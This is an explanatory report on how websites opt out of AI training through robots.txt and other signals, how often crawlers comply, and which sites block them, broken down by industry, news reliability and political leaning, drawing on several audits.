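# How AI crawler opt-outs change whose writing trains language models

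## How websites opt out and how web text reaches a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people have put on the web. Programs called crawlers gather this text by fetching web pages automatically. Each crawler identifies itself to sites by a name, such as GPTBot (OpenAI's) or ClaudeBot (Anthropic's). Since 2023, many websites have told these crawlers to stay out, usually through robots.txt, a text file that lists what named crawlers may fetch. Obeying the file is voluntary. An opt-out is any signal, in robots.txt or elsewhere, that a site refuses the use of its content for AI training.

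The sites that block AI crawlers are not a random sample of the web, but their blocks may barely change the corpus (the body of text on which a model trains), because older copies and reposts can fill the gap. Even if the corpus does shift, the facts and political stances in the model's output may not visibly change. Whether a block removes any text from a corpus depends on how the text gets there.

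### From a news article to a model

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an article. Some weeks later, Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, may fetch it. Common Crawl is a non-profit that archives web pages and publishes them in periodic releases that anyone can download. The release holds the article as it stood on the day CCBot fetched it. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (Cui, Zha and colleagues, 2025) lists five training corpora that draw on this archive, including C4, The Pile and RedPajama. OpenAI and Google also run their own crawls, so the article may reach them without passing through Common Crawl.

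Raw web archives make poor training material, so corpus builders remove menus, advertisements and cookie notices, sort the pages by language, and discard whatever looks like spam or machine-generated filler. Newspapers share stories, and the same article may appear on a dozen sites, so the builders then use software to find identical or nearly identical texts and delete the surplus copies. FineWeb, a widely used English corpus, was built from Common Crawl through a similar process.

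Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, uses the text that remains. The developer splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal parameters to better predict the next token. One budget article among trillions of tokens changes the parameters very little. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers, using example requests with good responses and feedback on the model's own replies. Web text can enter here too. A finished chatbot may also load the article live when a user asks about the school budget. The text is then available to the model for that conversation only, and its parameters don't change.

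### Reading a robots.txt file

Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, when the growing number of web robots had begun to burden servers. Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, trace how search companies adopted it by custom until the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, codified it in September 2022. Now suppose that the newspaper decides in autumn 2023 to keep AI companies out, and puts this file at the top level of its site:

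```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /admin/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The asterisk in the first group stands for every crawler not named elsewhere in the file. Those crawlers should keep out of addresses that begin with /admin/ and may fetch the rest. In the next group, the lone slash after "Disallow" means that GPTBot and CCBot should stay out of the whole site. The last group disallows everything except the press releases for Google-Extended, because the longer path takes precedence when two rules match the same address.

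ClaudeBot appears nowhere in this file. It therefore falls under the asterisk, and it may fetch the budget article. An owner who meant to refuse AI training in general has refused two crawlers and a Google setting. Slips like this are easy to make, because the format works by name and the names keep multiplying. In a survey of 582,281 robots.txt files, Cui and colleagues counted 5,880 conflicts between the rules for AI companies' own bots and the rule for CCBot. A site that shuts out GPTBot and admits CCBot has left its text in a public archive that OpenAI can download like anyone else. (Four large developers backed a single shared "no AI training" entry in October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*; it would spare owners the list of names, at least for those four.)

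### Which crawlers train models

Not every AI company's bot collects training text. The main names fall out as follows.

| Name in robots.txt | Operator | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Collects pages that may go into training |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Collects pages that may go into training |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Collects pages for a public archive, from which others build corpora |
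| Google-Extended | Google | No crawler; a permission covering pages that Google's ordinary crawlers fetch |
| OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot | OpenAI, Anthropic | Index pages for search answers |
| ChatGPT-User, Claude-User | OpenAI, Anthropic | Load a page when a user's question calls for it |

Each setting works independently. OpenAI tells site owners that they can allow OAI-SearchBot, and so appear in ChatGPT's search answers, while blocking GPTBot. Many owners make this distinction. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked GPTBot and 6.5% blocked ChatGPT-User.

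Unlike the other entries in the table, Google-Extended is a control token that, according to Google, has no user-agent string of its own, so no crawler visits sites under that name. Google's existing crawlers still fetch the page, and the token controls whether Google may use it to improve its Gemini models. It has no effect on Google Search. Google also offers a separate control that keeps pages out of the AI-written answers in Search, but this does not opt them out of training. On its help page, Google directs owners who want to limit training to Google-Extended.

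### Refusals outside the crawler list

Terms of service are the older way to opt out, and many sites use them to forbid AI training. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues in which such terms covered 45% of the C4 corpus, while robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered a little over 5% of the tokens in C4 and two similar corpora. Sites' terms and their robots.txt files often contradicted each other. Crawlers act on robots.txt and not on terms of service, so the terms matter mainly in court, where their force is unsettled. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a US appeals court held that the federal anti-hacking statute did not apply to a company that scraped LinkedIn in defiance of its robots.txt, and pointed to contract, copyright and trespass claims instead.

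Chang and He argue that robots.txt can form a contract, which a crawler's operator accepts by sending the crawler to the site. Contract law requires that the site owner get something of value in return, and Chang and He point to the visitors and visibility that a search engine brings. This argument fits Googlebot much better than GPTBot because, as Chowdhury notes, collecting pages for training by design sends no visitors back.

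Content Signals are meant to let a website set rules by how its content will be used, not just by the crawler's name. Cloudflare, whose network stands between visitors and more than a fifth of all web domains, introduced them as an extra line in robots.txt. The line originally covered three uses: search, input to an AI answer, and AI training. A newspaper can write "search=yes, ai-train=no" and cover every crawler at once. But the line is only a request, and nothing enforces it if a crawler's operator ignores it. Websites also have other ways to opt out. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC, counts at least ten independent mechanisms, some in site-wide files and some inside image files, and warns that they do not always agree.

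A site can also block a crawler at the network, where the server (or Cloudflare on its behalf) declines to deliver the page. This doesn't depend on the crawler's good will, but the server still has to recognise the crawler. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of using undeclared crawler names and rotating networks to fetch pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler. Network blocks also cannot separate the purposes of a visit. Googlebot makes one visit for Search and for everything else, so a server cannot admit it for Search alone. Cloudflare responded by announcing that from September 15, 2026, customers who block training would block Googlebot too, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication. That would hurt most newspapers badly, because it would also stop Google from crawling them for Search. Blocking the internet addresses of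 Anthropic's ClaudeBot also stops it from reading the site's robots.txt file, and the company says such a block may not guarantee a lasting opt-out.

### Old copies, reposts and chats

The newspaper added its block in autumn 2023, but CCBot had already fetched the budget article that spring, so the copy stays in the spring release. Robots.txt governs fetching, and developers can train on the archive without fetching the page again. Some corpus builders delete older pages from sites that block today (retroactive filtering), but the protocol does not require this.

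Company policies also apply to future collection. Anthropic says that blocking ClaudeBot signals that a site's "future materials" should be excluded from its training data. OpenAI says more broadly that a block indicates that the site's content should not be used in training, but it does not say what happens to copies it already holds. Under either policy, a model that has finished training keeps what it learned. The next corpus built from the whole archive will therefore still include the newspaper's coverage up to 2023, but it will lack later articles, and the number missing will grow every year.

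Robots.txt covers only the site that publishes it, so a copy of the same text elsewhere falls under another site's rules. In a position paper for an IETF workshop, OpenAI called robots.txt an incomplete solution because creators often do not control the sites where their work appears, and because others quote, review and repost it. Deduplication may remove a reposted copy of a newspaper article if the newspaper's own page is in the archive, but if that page is missing, the copy stays because it has nothing to duplicate. Companies can also buy scraped text. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes an executive at the advertising company Raptive, who observes that the backers of the shared signal have not promised to avoid third-party scrapers or Common Crawl.

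An article could also reach a model through user chats. If someone pastes it into a chatbot, or asks a question that makes ChatGPT-User load it, the text becomes part of a conversation, and the company could then train on it if it trains on conversations. How often this happens, if at all, is unknown. OpenAI promises not to train its foundation models on data from its advertisement-checking bot, but its crawler overview contains no matching promise for ChatGPT-User.

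Cui and colleagues tested models on 2,622 sentences from nine categories of website and found that closed models had memorised 382 of them and open models 93. For some sites that refuse AI bots, including the news sites al.com and pennlive.com, models produced nearly the same sentences as the original articles. The researchers also found text from refusing sites in FineWeb. They count the memorised sentences among their cases of robots.txt violations. The sentences show that the models contain text from sites that refuse AI bots, but they are weaker evidence that crawlers ignored robots.txt, since a crawler could have collected the text lawfully before the site blocked it, or from someone else's copy.

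### How far crawlers obey

Cui and colleagues list the well-known training crawlers GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot among the bots whose owners have publicly said they honour robots.txt, but found no official specification for Bytespider, a bot belonging to TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

Researchers used controlled robots.txt experiments and 40 days of anonymised web logs from their own institution to see how 130 self-declared bots responded in practice. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, which is a problem for opt-outs because a full refusal is the strictest rule. Some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. But the 130 bots were a mixed population, so their average behaviour is weak evidence of how GPTBot in particular behaves.

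Bots that load pages for users have a poor record of obeying robots.txt. Cui and colleagues disallowed certain addresses on a web server they had set up, and ChatGPT-User fetched them anyway, at a time when OpenAI's documentation still promised compliance. OpenAI removed that promise on December 9, 2025, according to PPC Land, and now warns in its documentation that robots.txt "may not apply" to visits started by a user. Anthropic still says that all its bots obey robots.txt. The latest figures come from TollBit, which sells content licensing and bot monitoring and so has a stake in the results. In the first half of 2026, PPC Land reports, about 15% of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached disallowed addresses. Two of those fetchers, ChatGPT-User and Bytespider, each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites whose robots.txt files named them.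 TollBit counts every such request as a bypass, whatever the operator's stated policy, and its figure does not cover training crawlers.

A crawler can obey robots.txt while rarely requesting it, because it needs to read the file only once before fetching many pages. The monitoring firm ScalePost recently tracked about a billion requests from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI over 30 days, and Abu-Fadel reports that just 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. This low share doesn't show that the crawlers ignore the file, since a crawler that reads it once and then loads about 670 permitted pages would produce the same percentage.

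A site that uses the Google-Extended token to refuse training can't tell from its server logs whether Google complies, so it has to trust Google. Googlebot makes the same visits whether or not the site has refused, and Google applies the refusal later, on its own machines.

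## Which kinds of website block AI crawlers

Until the summer of 2023, site owners had little reason to name an AI crawler in robots.txt. OpenAI announced that August that GPTBot would obey the file, and Google introduced Google-Extended in September. Blocking rose sharply, most of all on large sites that make their money from text. Small company sites, shops and personal pages make up most of the web, and nearly all of them still don't block AI crawlers.

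### Three training corpora, 2023 to 2024

In the first large audit, *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined about 14,000 of the domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open corpora made from Common Crawl. Their head sample was the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each corpus, 3,950 in all because the lists overlap. Their random sample was 10,000 of the 10.1 million domains that appear in all three corpora. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to recover each site's robots.txt and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

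In this count, a token is restricted if it comes from a domain whose robots.txt bars at least one AI-related crawler from the whole site. The crawlers considered are those of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta, plus those of Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, whose collections have ended up in training data. Restricted tokens are still in the existing corpus. C4 holds text that Common Crawl's CCBot collected in April 2019, four years before OpenAI introduced GPTBot. The count estimates how much text a developer would lose by rebuilding the corpus from scratch and honouring every block.

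Restricted tokens rose from about 1% of the three corpora in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. In the head sample, their share rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year, depending on the corpus. Among the news sites in that sample, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. The whole-corpus figures are less certain, with margins of about two percentage points either way, because they rely on a random sample to represent millions of unchecked domains.

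Half of the 2,000 largest domains in the audit are news sites or periodicals, compared with 5.3% of the random sample. A quarter of the largest domains have paywalls and over half carry advertisements, compared with 1.6% and 5.4% of the random sample. In the random sample, 71% of domains belong to organisations or individuals presenting themselves. It is therefore unclear from the audit whether large sites block AI crawlers because they are large or because so many of them sell journalism.

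A token counts as restricted if its website blocks even one crawler, so the totals overstate what most companies would lose. In the head of C4, sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% each for Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI training and 4.1% for Meta. Some of these gaps look accidental. On 4.5% of websites, the owner had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic said were not its own, but not ClaudeBot.

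Longpre and colleagues also projected the trend a year ahead with a standard time-series model. They expected robots.txt to restrict a further 2–4% of all tokens by April 2025, and a further 7–11% of the tokens in the head sample. Most later surveys count sites instead of tokens, so they can confirm the direction of this forecast but not its size. HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025), a chapter in a yearly survey of millions of sites, reports that 4.2% of mobile sites named GPTBot in robots.txt in 2025, up from 2.7% in 2024. (Naming a crawler isn't always blocking it, though usually it is.)

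### Why terms of service gave a much higher figure

The same audit found that restrictive terms of service covered 45% of C4, while robots.txt blocks covered about 5%. The figure for terms is much larger because it includes any terms that forbid crawling or AI use, and clauses against crawling, commercial reuse or competing services were already common before chatbots. Terms that mention generative AI became widespread only in 2024.

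A site also loses less by forbidding all crawling in its terms of service than in its robots.txt. Crawlers don't act on terms of service, so a newspaper can ban every robot there and still appear in Google Search. The same ban in robots.txt would block Googlebot.

Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites on the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German webs in October 2026 and searched a sample of their terms pages for explicit refusals of text mining or AI training. An estimated 0.005% to 0.092% of sites had one, depending on the country. These figures are far below 45% partly because they count sites instead of tokens, and partly because they cover ordinary European sites instead of the sources of an English corpus. The definition also matters a great deal, because the 45% includes text covered by any clause against crawling or AI, and few of those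 clauses record a decision about AI in particular.

### Sites, visits and tokens

Imagine a web of 100 sites on which five block GPTBot: a video platform and four newspapers.

| Kind of site | Number | Blocks GPTBot | Visits a day | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video platform | 1 | Yes | 500,000 | 10 million |
| Newspapers | 4 | Yes | 200,000 | 190 million |
| Shops, firms and blogs | 95 | No | 300,000 | 800 million |

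Only 5% of the sites block AI crawlers, but those sites receive 70% of the visits and hold 20% of the text. The video platform accounts for much of the visits total but contributes little to training a language model. Most of the training text is spread across small sites that few people visit.

On the real web, the share of content that is restricted also depends on how it is measured. Longpre and colleagues found that robots.txt restrictions cover 38.4% of the 100 domains with the most tokens, 26.5% of the top 2,000 and 3.4% of the random sample, but 5.0% to 6.6% of the tokens in each corpus. Counting sites shows how many owners refuse, but counting tokens is a better way to estimate what a model might lose. That loss also depends on the corpus. News and periodicals supply an estimated 11.5% of the tokens in C4 and 22.9% of those in Dolma, so a block by every newspaper would remove about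 twice as large a share of Dolma as of C4.

### The million most visited sites in 2025

For *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti started with the million most visited sites in Google's records of what Chrome users load. Those sites accounted for 95% of page loads in Chrome in August 2025. The records cover only users who agreed to share their data, and they underrepresent China. The researchers sorted the sites by subject using categories that Cloudflare maintains so that parents and schools can filter the web.

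Of the thousand most popular sites, 25.2% fully blocked GPTBot, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000 and 10.6% of the top million. These figures count each site equally, regardless of traffic. Weighting by visits would probably raise the 10.6% figure, because the most popular sites block much more often.

A site's subject matters about as much as its popularity. More than 14% of news and politics sites and more than 14% of entertainment sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shopping sites. Shopping is the largest category, with 18.6% of the list, so it pulls the average down. Across all the million sites, 4.0% blocked Googlebot, a share that has stayed flat since 2023. Some sites block all robots, and the shopping sites that block GPTBot may mostly be among them.

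Cloudflare's 14% blocking rate for news is lower than the 34.2% that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found among 3,668 outlets listed by a media-rating site. Rates within that list also vary steeply with reliability and political leaning. Cloudflare's category is much broader, covering government and campaign sites as well as the press, in every country. The blocking rate for "news sites" therefore depends on which sites a survey includes.

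### Measurements from 2026

*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) has the clearest recent count. It covers 202,335 sites that ranked in the top ten of US Google results pages carrying an AI-written answer, using their robots.txt files as they stood before August 31, 2026. Of these sites, 14,638 blocked Google-Extended and another 7,251 blocked only other AI crawlers, such as GPTBot, for a total of 10.8%. About half of the blocking sites were publishers or news sites.

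Liu also separated the owners who wrote their own rule from those who accepted a ready-made one. Nearly two thirds of the sites that blocked Google-Extended did so through a file that Cloudflare manages for its customers, who can turn on the whole list of blocks with one click. The owners of the other 5,400 sites, which included nearly all of the large ones, had written the rule themselves.

Among ordinary sites the rates are far lower. Lawenda found that the share of sites opting out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These figures are probably somewhat low, because domain lists made from Common Crawl miss many sites that block its crawler. Sites on the Tranco list, a popularity ranking, opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest of their national web. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% opted out. The rate was also low in an older and much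 larger count. For *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI*, Dinzinger, Heß and Granitzer (2024) examined 42 million robots.txt files in December 2023 and found that 1.6% blocked Google-Extended, which had launched three months earlier.

All of these surveys would miss refusals that sites put in newer files. *From robots.txt to ai.txt* (Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, 2026) looked for such files on about four million domains from the Tranco list, including ai.txt, which sets permissions for AI companies, and llms.txt, which describes a site's contents for language models. Robots.txt remained the dominant way to permit or refuse crawlers. Sites were only beginning to adopt the AI-specific permission files, especially technology sites, and ai.txt seldom contradicted robots.txt where a site had both.

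Network-level blocks are a bigger gap in surveys of robots.txt, because they leave no trace in any file. In 2026, the data vendor HasData used a single data-centre address to request pages from publishers' sites. The sites delivered the page 83.8% of the time when the request appeared to come from a browser, and 54.2% when it appeared to come from GPTBot. A survey of robots.txt alone would therefore understate how many publishers block GPTBot.

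In *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, Andrews reports for Zyte that 39.9% of 11,100 top landing pages effectively shut out AI crawlers, but this figure is unreliable. Zyte sells web-scraping tools, so a closing web is good publicity for it. The figure combines the 12.7% of pages that name an AI crawler in a Disallow rule with the 27.2% that supposedly refuse all robots through the asterisk. Andrews concedes that many of the asterisk rules may be older than the AI dispute. Another chart in Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) puts sites with a blanket "Disallow: /" at just 1.4%. Lawenda's data also make it unlikely that a quarter of the web refuses every robot. Adding blanket refusals to the count moved the range across the five countries only from 0.70–3.82% to 1.19–4.03%.

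The 12.7% is more believable, and Zyte breaks it down by industry. Newspapers lead with 64%, followed by publishing with 49% and mass media with 43%. Restaurants and insurers are at 3%, and market research firms are at zero. Andrews attributes the ranking to what each industry sells, because a newspaper's text is its product, while a logistics firm's website only advertises a service. That would also explain the low rate among shops in the Chrome list, but it fits less well with the 30% that Zyte reports for retail. However, popular retailers are a different group from the many small shops in the top million, and a rule that names an AI crawler may cover only part of a site. Some of these percentages must also rest on few sites, since the 11,100 pages are spread over at least 30 industries.

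According to TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026), rules that explicitly allow GPTBot tripled in the year to September 2026, though sites still blocked training crawlers more often than crawlers that fetch pages to answer users' questions. The analysis draws on Cloudflare's public statistics service, which reads the robots.txt files of Cloudflare's top 10,000 domains every week and separates full blocks from partial ones, as described in Cloudflare's *No hallucinations here*. Many domains neither allow nor block AI crawlers in robots.txt. In an earlier count, Cloudflare found the file on only 37% of its top 10,000 domains, and 7.8% of those files disallowed GPTBot.

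Such counts can also change without any site owner editing a file. HasData reports that a change at Cloudflare on September 15, 2026, removed Cloudflare's managed AI notice from the sites that carried it. The change cannot have removed every managed block, because Lawenda still found Cloudflare's managed robots.txt on 0.32% to 2.09% of the sites Cloudflare serves in the five countries that October.

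## News outlets by reliability and political leaning

Reliable news outlets block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones. Moderate outlets also block more often than partisan ones, but whether right-leaning outlets block less than left-leaning ones depends on how researchers measure leaning. Most of the evidence comes from two studies of robots.txt files. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compares reputable news sites with misinformation sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) covers both reliability and leaning. Of the roughly 500 news publishers that IPTC tracks worldwide, 38.1% block GPTBot and about half block no AI crawler.

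### How Media Bias/Fact Check rates outlets

Both studies take their labels from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an independent website whose staff assess news outlets by hand. MBFC gives an outlet a political label (such as Left-Center or Least Biased), a grade for factual reporting (from very low to very high), and a rating for overall credibility. It has separate labels, Questionable Source and Conspiracy-Pseudoscience, for sites it considers unreliable.

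In 2023, Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert reliability ratings of news sites, including those from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), and found that they were generally highly correlated. Critics, including the *Columbia Journalism Review*, object that MBFC's judgments are subjective and may be inconsistent. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues acknowledge the subjectivity and add that MBFC mostly covers English-language sources.

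Random labeling errors would make reliable and unreliable sites look more alike than they are, so such errors can't explain a large gap between the two groups, but a consistent bias could. Sites that MBFC marks down often disclose little about who edits them, and a site with no visible editor may also have nobody maintaining its robots.txt file. Part of the gap may therefore come from how professionally a site is run, regardless of how accurate its articles are.

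### Reputable and misinformation sites

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the two ends of MBFC's list. Their 3,369 reputable sites all had high or very high grades for factual reporting, high credibility, and a label of Left-Center, Least Biased, Right-Center or Pro-Science. Their 710 misinformation sites had one of the two labels for unreliable sources, low or very low factual grades, and low credibility. The study leaves out the middle of the list, as well as firmly left-wing or right-wing outlets with good factual records. Every reputable site in it is therefore politically moderate, so the comparison can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of political moderation.

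The researchers fetched each site's robots.txt file from seven locations, in case responses varied by region, and checked whether it fully blocked any of 63 AI-related crawlers. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of reputable sites blocked at least one, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. About a quarter of the working misinformation sites had no valid file, compared with under 4% of the reputable ones. Treating sites without a valid file as not blocking changes the rates to 58% for reputable sites and 7% for misinformation sites.

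Nearly all of the gap comes from whether a site mentions AI crawlers at all. Of the sites with a file, 61.3% of reputable sites named at least one AI crawler, compared with 12.3% of misinformation sites. When a reputable site names an AI crawler, it almost always blocks it completely. Most misinformation sites are open because their files don't mention AI crawlers, and only about 3% name one without fully blocking any.

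Internet Archive copies of sites' robots.txt files show that the share of reputable sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Over the same period, the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

The share of reputable sites blocking GPTBot levelled off early, at 52.8% in May 2024 and 52.5% a year later. During that year, sites mostly added other crawlers to their blocklists. The share blocking CCBot rose from 40.6% to 48.3%, and the share blocking "anthropic-ai", an older name associated with Anthropic, rose from 11.1% to 43.6%. The increase for CCBot matters most for open corpora, since most of them come from Common Crawl.

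In four of the six snapshots, owners of misinformation sites blocked PetalBot more often than any other crawler. PetalBot belongs to Huawei and gathers pages for a search engine, so some of the few blocks on these sites may have little to do with AI training.

Popularity could also explain this gap, because popular sites block more often and reputable outlets tend to be more popular. To test this, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the Tranco popularity ranks of the 1,908 reputable and 45 misinformation sites that blocked an AI crawler. The two groups looked similar down to about rank 10,000 and then diverged, which the researchers take as evidence that popularity alone does not determine whether a site blocks. The test is weak because it covers only sites that block and includes so few misinformation sites. Comparing the blocking rates of reputable and misinformation sites of similar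 rank would be a better test.

They came closer to that when they inspected the most popular misinformation sites by hand. Of the fourteen working sites that ranked in the top 10,000, four (29%) restricted AI crawlers. That is about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general, but half the rate for reputable sites in general. The sample is small, but the figures suggest that popularity explains part of the gap and leaves a large part unexplained.

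### Refusals at the server

Some sites refuse crawlers at the server, which robots.txt files do not show. To find these refusals, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage under a name of their own, then as ClaudeBot and as "anthropic-ai". They changed nothing else, so a site that answered the first request and refused the others was probably reacting to the name. A final request under their own name helped them discard sites whose responses had changed for other reasons.

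When the request used the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused it. When it used "anthropic-ai", 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites did. The two groups therefore refused ClaudeBot, the crawler that Anthropic actually uses, at nearly the same rate, despite the large gap between them in robots.txt.

Reputable sites were much more likely than misinformation sites to have a matching rule in robots.txt. Of the 486 reputable sites that refused both crawler names at the server, 230 also barred both in robots.txt, compared with only one of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both. One possible reason is that hosting or security companies set up the server blocks for misinformation sites, without the owners editing robots.txt. The researchers did not find out who had set the blocks.

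The supply of text looks less skewed toward misinformation sites when server-level blocks are counted along with robots.txt. In May 2025, 42% of reputable sites barred ClaudeBot in robots.txt, compared with 3% of misinformation sites, a ratio of fourteen to one. Including sites that refused it at the server raises these figures to roughly 51–59% and 26–28% respectively, depending on how much the two kinds of block overlap, and lowers the ratio to about two to one. The combined figures apply only to ClaudeBot because the researchers did not run the same test for GPTBot or CCBot.

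### Two measures of political leaning

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti grouped 3,668 news outlets by MBFC's political labels and, separately, by its factual grades. They also grouped about 15,200 domains of all kinds by the politics of their audiences.

| Basis of the grouping | Group | Share that fully blocks GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| MBFC's political label | Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| | Neutral | 58.0% |
| | Right-leaning | 4.1% |
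| MBFC's factual grade | High | 55.4% |
| | Mixed | 8.4% |
| | Low | 3.7% |
| Party of the people who share it | Mostly Democrats | 7.3% |
| | Balanced | 18.5% |
| | Mostly Republicans | 7.0% |

Outlets that MBFC labels left-leaning block GPTBot almost five times as often as those it labels right-leaning. But leaning and reliability overlap, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not break down blocking rates by both at once. Right-leaning outlets block at close to the same rate as outlets with low factual grades, which would make sense if many of the right-leaning outlets on the list also had low grades. The published figures can't show whether reliable right-leaning outlets block less often than equally reliable left-leaning ones.

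The researchers also don't say which of MBFC's labels they count as neutral. The choice could matter a lot, because MBFC labels some major newspapers, including the *New York Times*, as Left-Center, and moving them from one group to the other would change the rates for both.

The audience measure comes from earlier work by Robertson and colleagues, who linked half a million Twitter accounts to US voter registration records and collected the links those accounts shared. A domain scores −1 if only Democrats shared it, +1 if only Republicans did, and 0 if equal proportions of each party did. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call a domain hyperpartisan if it scores at most −0.5 or at least 0.5. If the score is the difference between the two proportions divided by their sum, which fits the definitions of −1, 0 and +1, a domain reaches 0.5 when Republicans share it at three times the rate Democrats do.

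By this measure, outlets at the two extremes block GPTBot at almost the same rate, and those in the middle block it more than twice as often. This gap is recent. In September 2022, before OpenAI and Google offered their opt-outs, 2.6% of balanced domains and 3.0% of skewed ones blocked CCBot.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not explain why the gap between left and right disappears, but the two measures cover quite different sites. The 15,200 domains include much more than news. In text from the hyperpartisan domains, "union" and "workers" appear together unusually often on the left, and "faith" and "God" on the right, which suggests that these domains include the sites of campaign groups, unions and churches. Such organisations want people to read their material, so they have little reason to block crawlers.

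A large number of these sites would make a gap between news outlets look smaller. If a fifth of the domains at each extreme were news outlets that block at MBFC's rates of 19.6% on the left and 4.1% on the right, and the rest blocked at 4%, the overall rates would be 7.1% on the left and 4.0% on the right. The gap would shrink from more than 15 percentage points to about three.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the actual rate on the right is 7.0%. Some of the sites that Republicans share must block more often than the outlets MBFC calls right-leaning. Local newspapers and broadcasters in conservative areas may be among them, since their readers are mostly Republicans but MBFC may consider their reporting neutral. The cut-off also affects the rates, because a newspaper that Democrats share at twice the rate Republicans do would score about −0.33 and count as balanced. If it blocked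 crawlers, it would raise the rate for the middle instead of the left.

The audience measure covers only American voters on Twitter, and people sometimes share an article to criticise it. Robertson and colleagues published their scores in 2018, and some audiences have surely changed since. On both measures, outlets in the political middle block AI crawlers more than those at the extremes. The idea that right-wing outlets are especially open to crawlers is based on MBFC's labels and on checks of individual sites.

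### Right-wing outlets in 2024 and 2026

In *Revealed*, Maher (2024) checked 106 leading English-language news sites for the trade publication Press Gazette in February 2024 and found that 60 blocked GPTBot. Fox News, Breitbart, Newsmax, Zero Hedge and GB News blocked no AI crawler, and the Drudge Report appeared to have no robots.txt file. But many other outlets were also open, including the *Independent*, Politico, the Daily Beast and every Reach site Maher checked. Reach publishes both the left-wing *Mirror* and the right-wing *Express*.

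Some right-wing outlets also blocked AI crawlers. In May 2024, *AI companies freeze out partisan media* (Tani, 2024) reported that the Daily Caller and the *Washington Examiner* blocked them, while the Daily Wire still allowed them.

In January 2026, Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that 79% of almost 100 top UK and US news sites blocked at least one training crawler. The data cover 11 AI crawlers and come from *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, a study by BuzzStream, which sells public relations software.

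| Outlet | February 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Blocked no AI crawler | Blocked none of the 11 |
| GB News | Blocked no AI crawler | Blocked none of the 11 |
| Drudge Report | Appeared to have no robots.txt file | Blocked none of the 11 |
| *Independent* | Blocked no AI crawler | Blocked none of the 11 |
| *Mirror*, *Express* | Blocked no AI crawler | Blocked training crawlers |
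| *New York Post* | Blocked four | Blocked all 11 |

The right-leaning *Daily Mail* and *Telegraph* also blocked all 11. (In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the *New York Post* admitting OpenAI's crawlers under a licence, so either it changed its file or BuzzStream misread it.) Large right-leaning newspapers thus behave much like other newspapers, while Fox News, GB News and the Drudge Report have stayed open to AI crawlers. Tobitt does not mention Breitbart, Newsmax, Zero Hedge or the Daily Wire, so their current policies are less clear.

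### Why reliable outlets block more

Publishers who explain their blocks usually talk about money. The *Telegraph*'s head of search optimisation, Harry Clarkson-Bennett, told BuzzStream that publishers get "almost no value exchange" from AI companies, which send few readers and mostly don't pay. Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, began blocking all but approved bots in May 2026. A Dow Jones executive described the change as a signal that other companies must negotiate for access (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*).

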